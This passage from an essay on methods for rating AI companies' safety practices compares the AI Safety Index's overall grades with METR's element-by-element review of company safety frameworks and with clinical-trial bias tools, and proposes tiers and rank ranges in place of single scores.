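A less strict version ranks companies by their worst grade, breaks ties on the second-worst, and so on. On the AI Safety Index, this gives the same order as averaging the letter grades. Readers who dislike scores that let good grades offset bad ones may therefore still object to the totals, but they have little reason to object to the order of the companies.

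### Component-wise reports on AI companies

A few organisations already compare AI companies without calculating an overall score. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether companies have kept the commitments they made at the Seoul summit. eWeek reported that UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 against high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. UC Berkeley found that the four met the practices to varying degrees and called for better documentation and controls, including after release.

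The most detailed example is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the twelve company safety frameworks that SaferAI also rates. The report lists which frameworks contain each of nine elements and quotes the relevant passages. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing models, some form of accountability, and how the company will update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to testing that draws out a model's full abilities.

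METR gives no total, but anyone can count:

| Elements present | Companies | SaferAI's 2025 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | 34%, 33%, 24%, 21%, 20%, 18% |
| 8 | Amazon | 18% |
| 7 | Magic | 11% |
| 6 | xAI | 16% |
| 5 | NVIDIA, Naver | 16%, 10% |
| 4 | Cohere | 8% |

The six companies with all nine elements are also SaferAI's top six, with Amazon and Microsoft tied. But counting elements gives Anthropic and Microsoft the same score, while SaferAI's raters gave Anthropic almost twice Microsoft's. A tick shows that a passage exists, so readers have to read the quotations to judge its quality.

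METR's tables are most useful for specific questions. One of them lists the dangers that each framework covers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework covered misalignment and harmful manipulation, and xAI's covered loss of control, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was crediting Meta with provisions on loss of control. A reader can match that change to one cell of a table but would struggle to find it in a grade that rose from D+ to C-.

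A yes-or-no table can also miss changes. METR counted Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development, based on a policy that Anthropic has since replaced with a weaker one. If a weaker condition still counts, Anthropic's entry would remain "yes".

### Readers will make their own total

Sterne and colleagues kept an overall judgement in RoB 2 because reviewers have to use their assessments. They recommend sorting the results in a meta-analysis by overall risk of bias, so that readers can see whether the stronger evidence agrees with the weaker. With only five separate judgements for each result, reviewers would have to devise their own way of sorting.

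When reviewers have to improvise, they do it inconsistently. Pacheco and Riera cite research showing that users of Cochrane's first tool reached their overall judgements in different ways. Pitre and colleagues had no standard tool for the kind of studies they were reviewing, so they made up their own criteria. They used a worst-domain rule, counting a result as low-risk overall only if it was low or probably low on every criterion. One of them, Dena Zeraatkar, later helped develop ROBUST-RCT, the tool without an overall judgement.

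The same would probably happen with AI companies. The index's profile has 54 grades, and few journalists or buyers will weigh them all. If the institute dropped its total, some would average the letters, some would count Fs, and others would pick the domain that suited their argument. The institute's method is at least public and the same for every company. Numbers also help people navigate a lot of evidence, as Oliver Habryka said in the dispute over AI Lab Watch.

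### Tiers, rank ranges and published tests

The institute could, for example, publish a range of ranks for each company, which would give readers a summary without implying that it can tell fifth place from sixth. The third column of the table below shows these ranges for July 2026. Each range covers the company's place in the published order and its places when the letter grades are averaged across all six domains or with any one left out. Companies that tie share the higher place.

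The last two columns account for the possibility of a different panel of reviewers. Two companies count as interchangeable if their totals differ by less than twice the error estimated earlier for four reviewers per domain.

| Company | Published rank | Other domain choices | New panel, reviewers differ by half a grade | New panel, reviewers differ by a full grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
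| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4–6 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5–7 | 5–7 | 4–9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 5–6 | 5–7 | 4–9 |
| xAI | 7 | 5–7 | 5–8 | 5–9 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 7–9 | 5–9 |
| Mistral | 9 | 8–9 | 8–9 | 5–9 |

The ranges in the last column are too wide at the bottom of the table, where reviewers gave mostly Fs and can't have differed that much. But in every column the top three developers stay separate from the other six, so there are two natural tiers, with Meta probably at the top of the lower one. The institute could calculate better ranges because it has the individual grades.

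With tiers, a small difference in score can still put two companies in different categories, as it can with a C and a C+. It is safer to draw boundaries only at large gaps, such as the 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta, even if some editions then have only two tiers. A fixed number of tiers would force the institute to split companies it can't tell apart.

The profile should appear next to the tier, so that readers can see any failures behind a good average. An entry for xAI might read "Lower tier, ranked fifth to eighth, with Fs in Current Harms, Existential Safety and Governance." This is short enough for a headline writer to use and keeps the useful part of the worst-domain rule. The institute could publish the weight tests in the same place, along with the unrounded domain scores that others would need to repeat them.

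Four habits from the trial tools would also transfer:

- **Separate facts from judgements.** The institute's staff could record whether a company has, say, a whistleblowing policy, as in ROBUST-RCT's first step, and the reviewers could then judge how much any gap matters. Readers would see which of the two they disagreed with.
- **Mark silence as silence.** A company that published poor tests could get the same F for Risk Assessment as DeepSeek, which gave reviewers little or nothing to assess. A "no information" label would tell them apart, and reviewers could still grade silence harshly if they explained why.
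- **Leave out indirect signs.** Sterne and colleagues excluded a trial's funding source from RoB 2, although it is linked to trial results, because it would act through the five domains. By the same reasoning, a scorecard would judge a company's safety framework and give no extra points for having signed a promise to write one.
- **Practise first.** Reviewers could all grade the same two companies, compare notes, and write down how they will treat recurring problems such as military contracts. The cannabis reviewers' 40 hours suggest that this is expensive, and seven busy experts may not agree to it.

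This kind of practice would make reviewers agree more often, including on any mistake in their shared instructions. The institute would need to publish the instructions with the grades so that outsiders could spot such a mistake.
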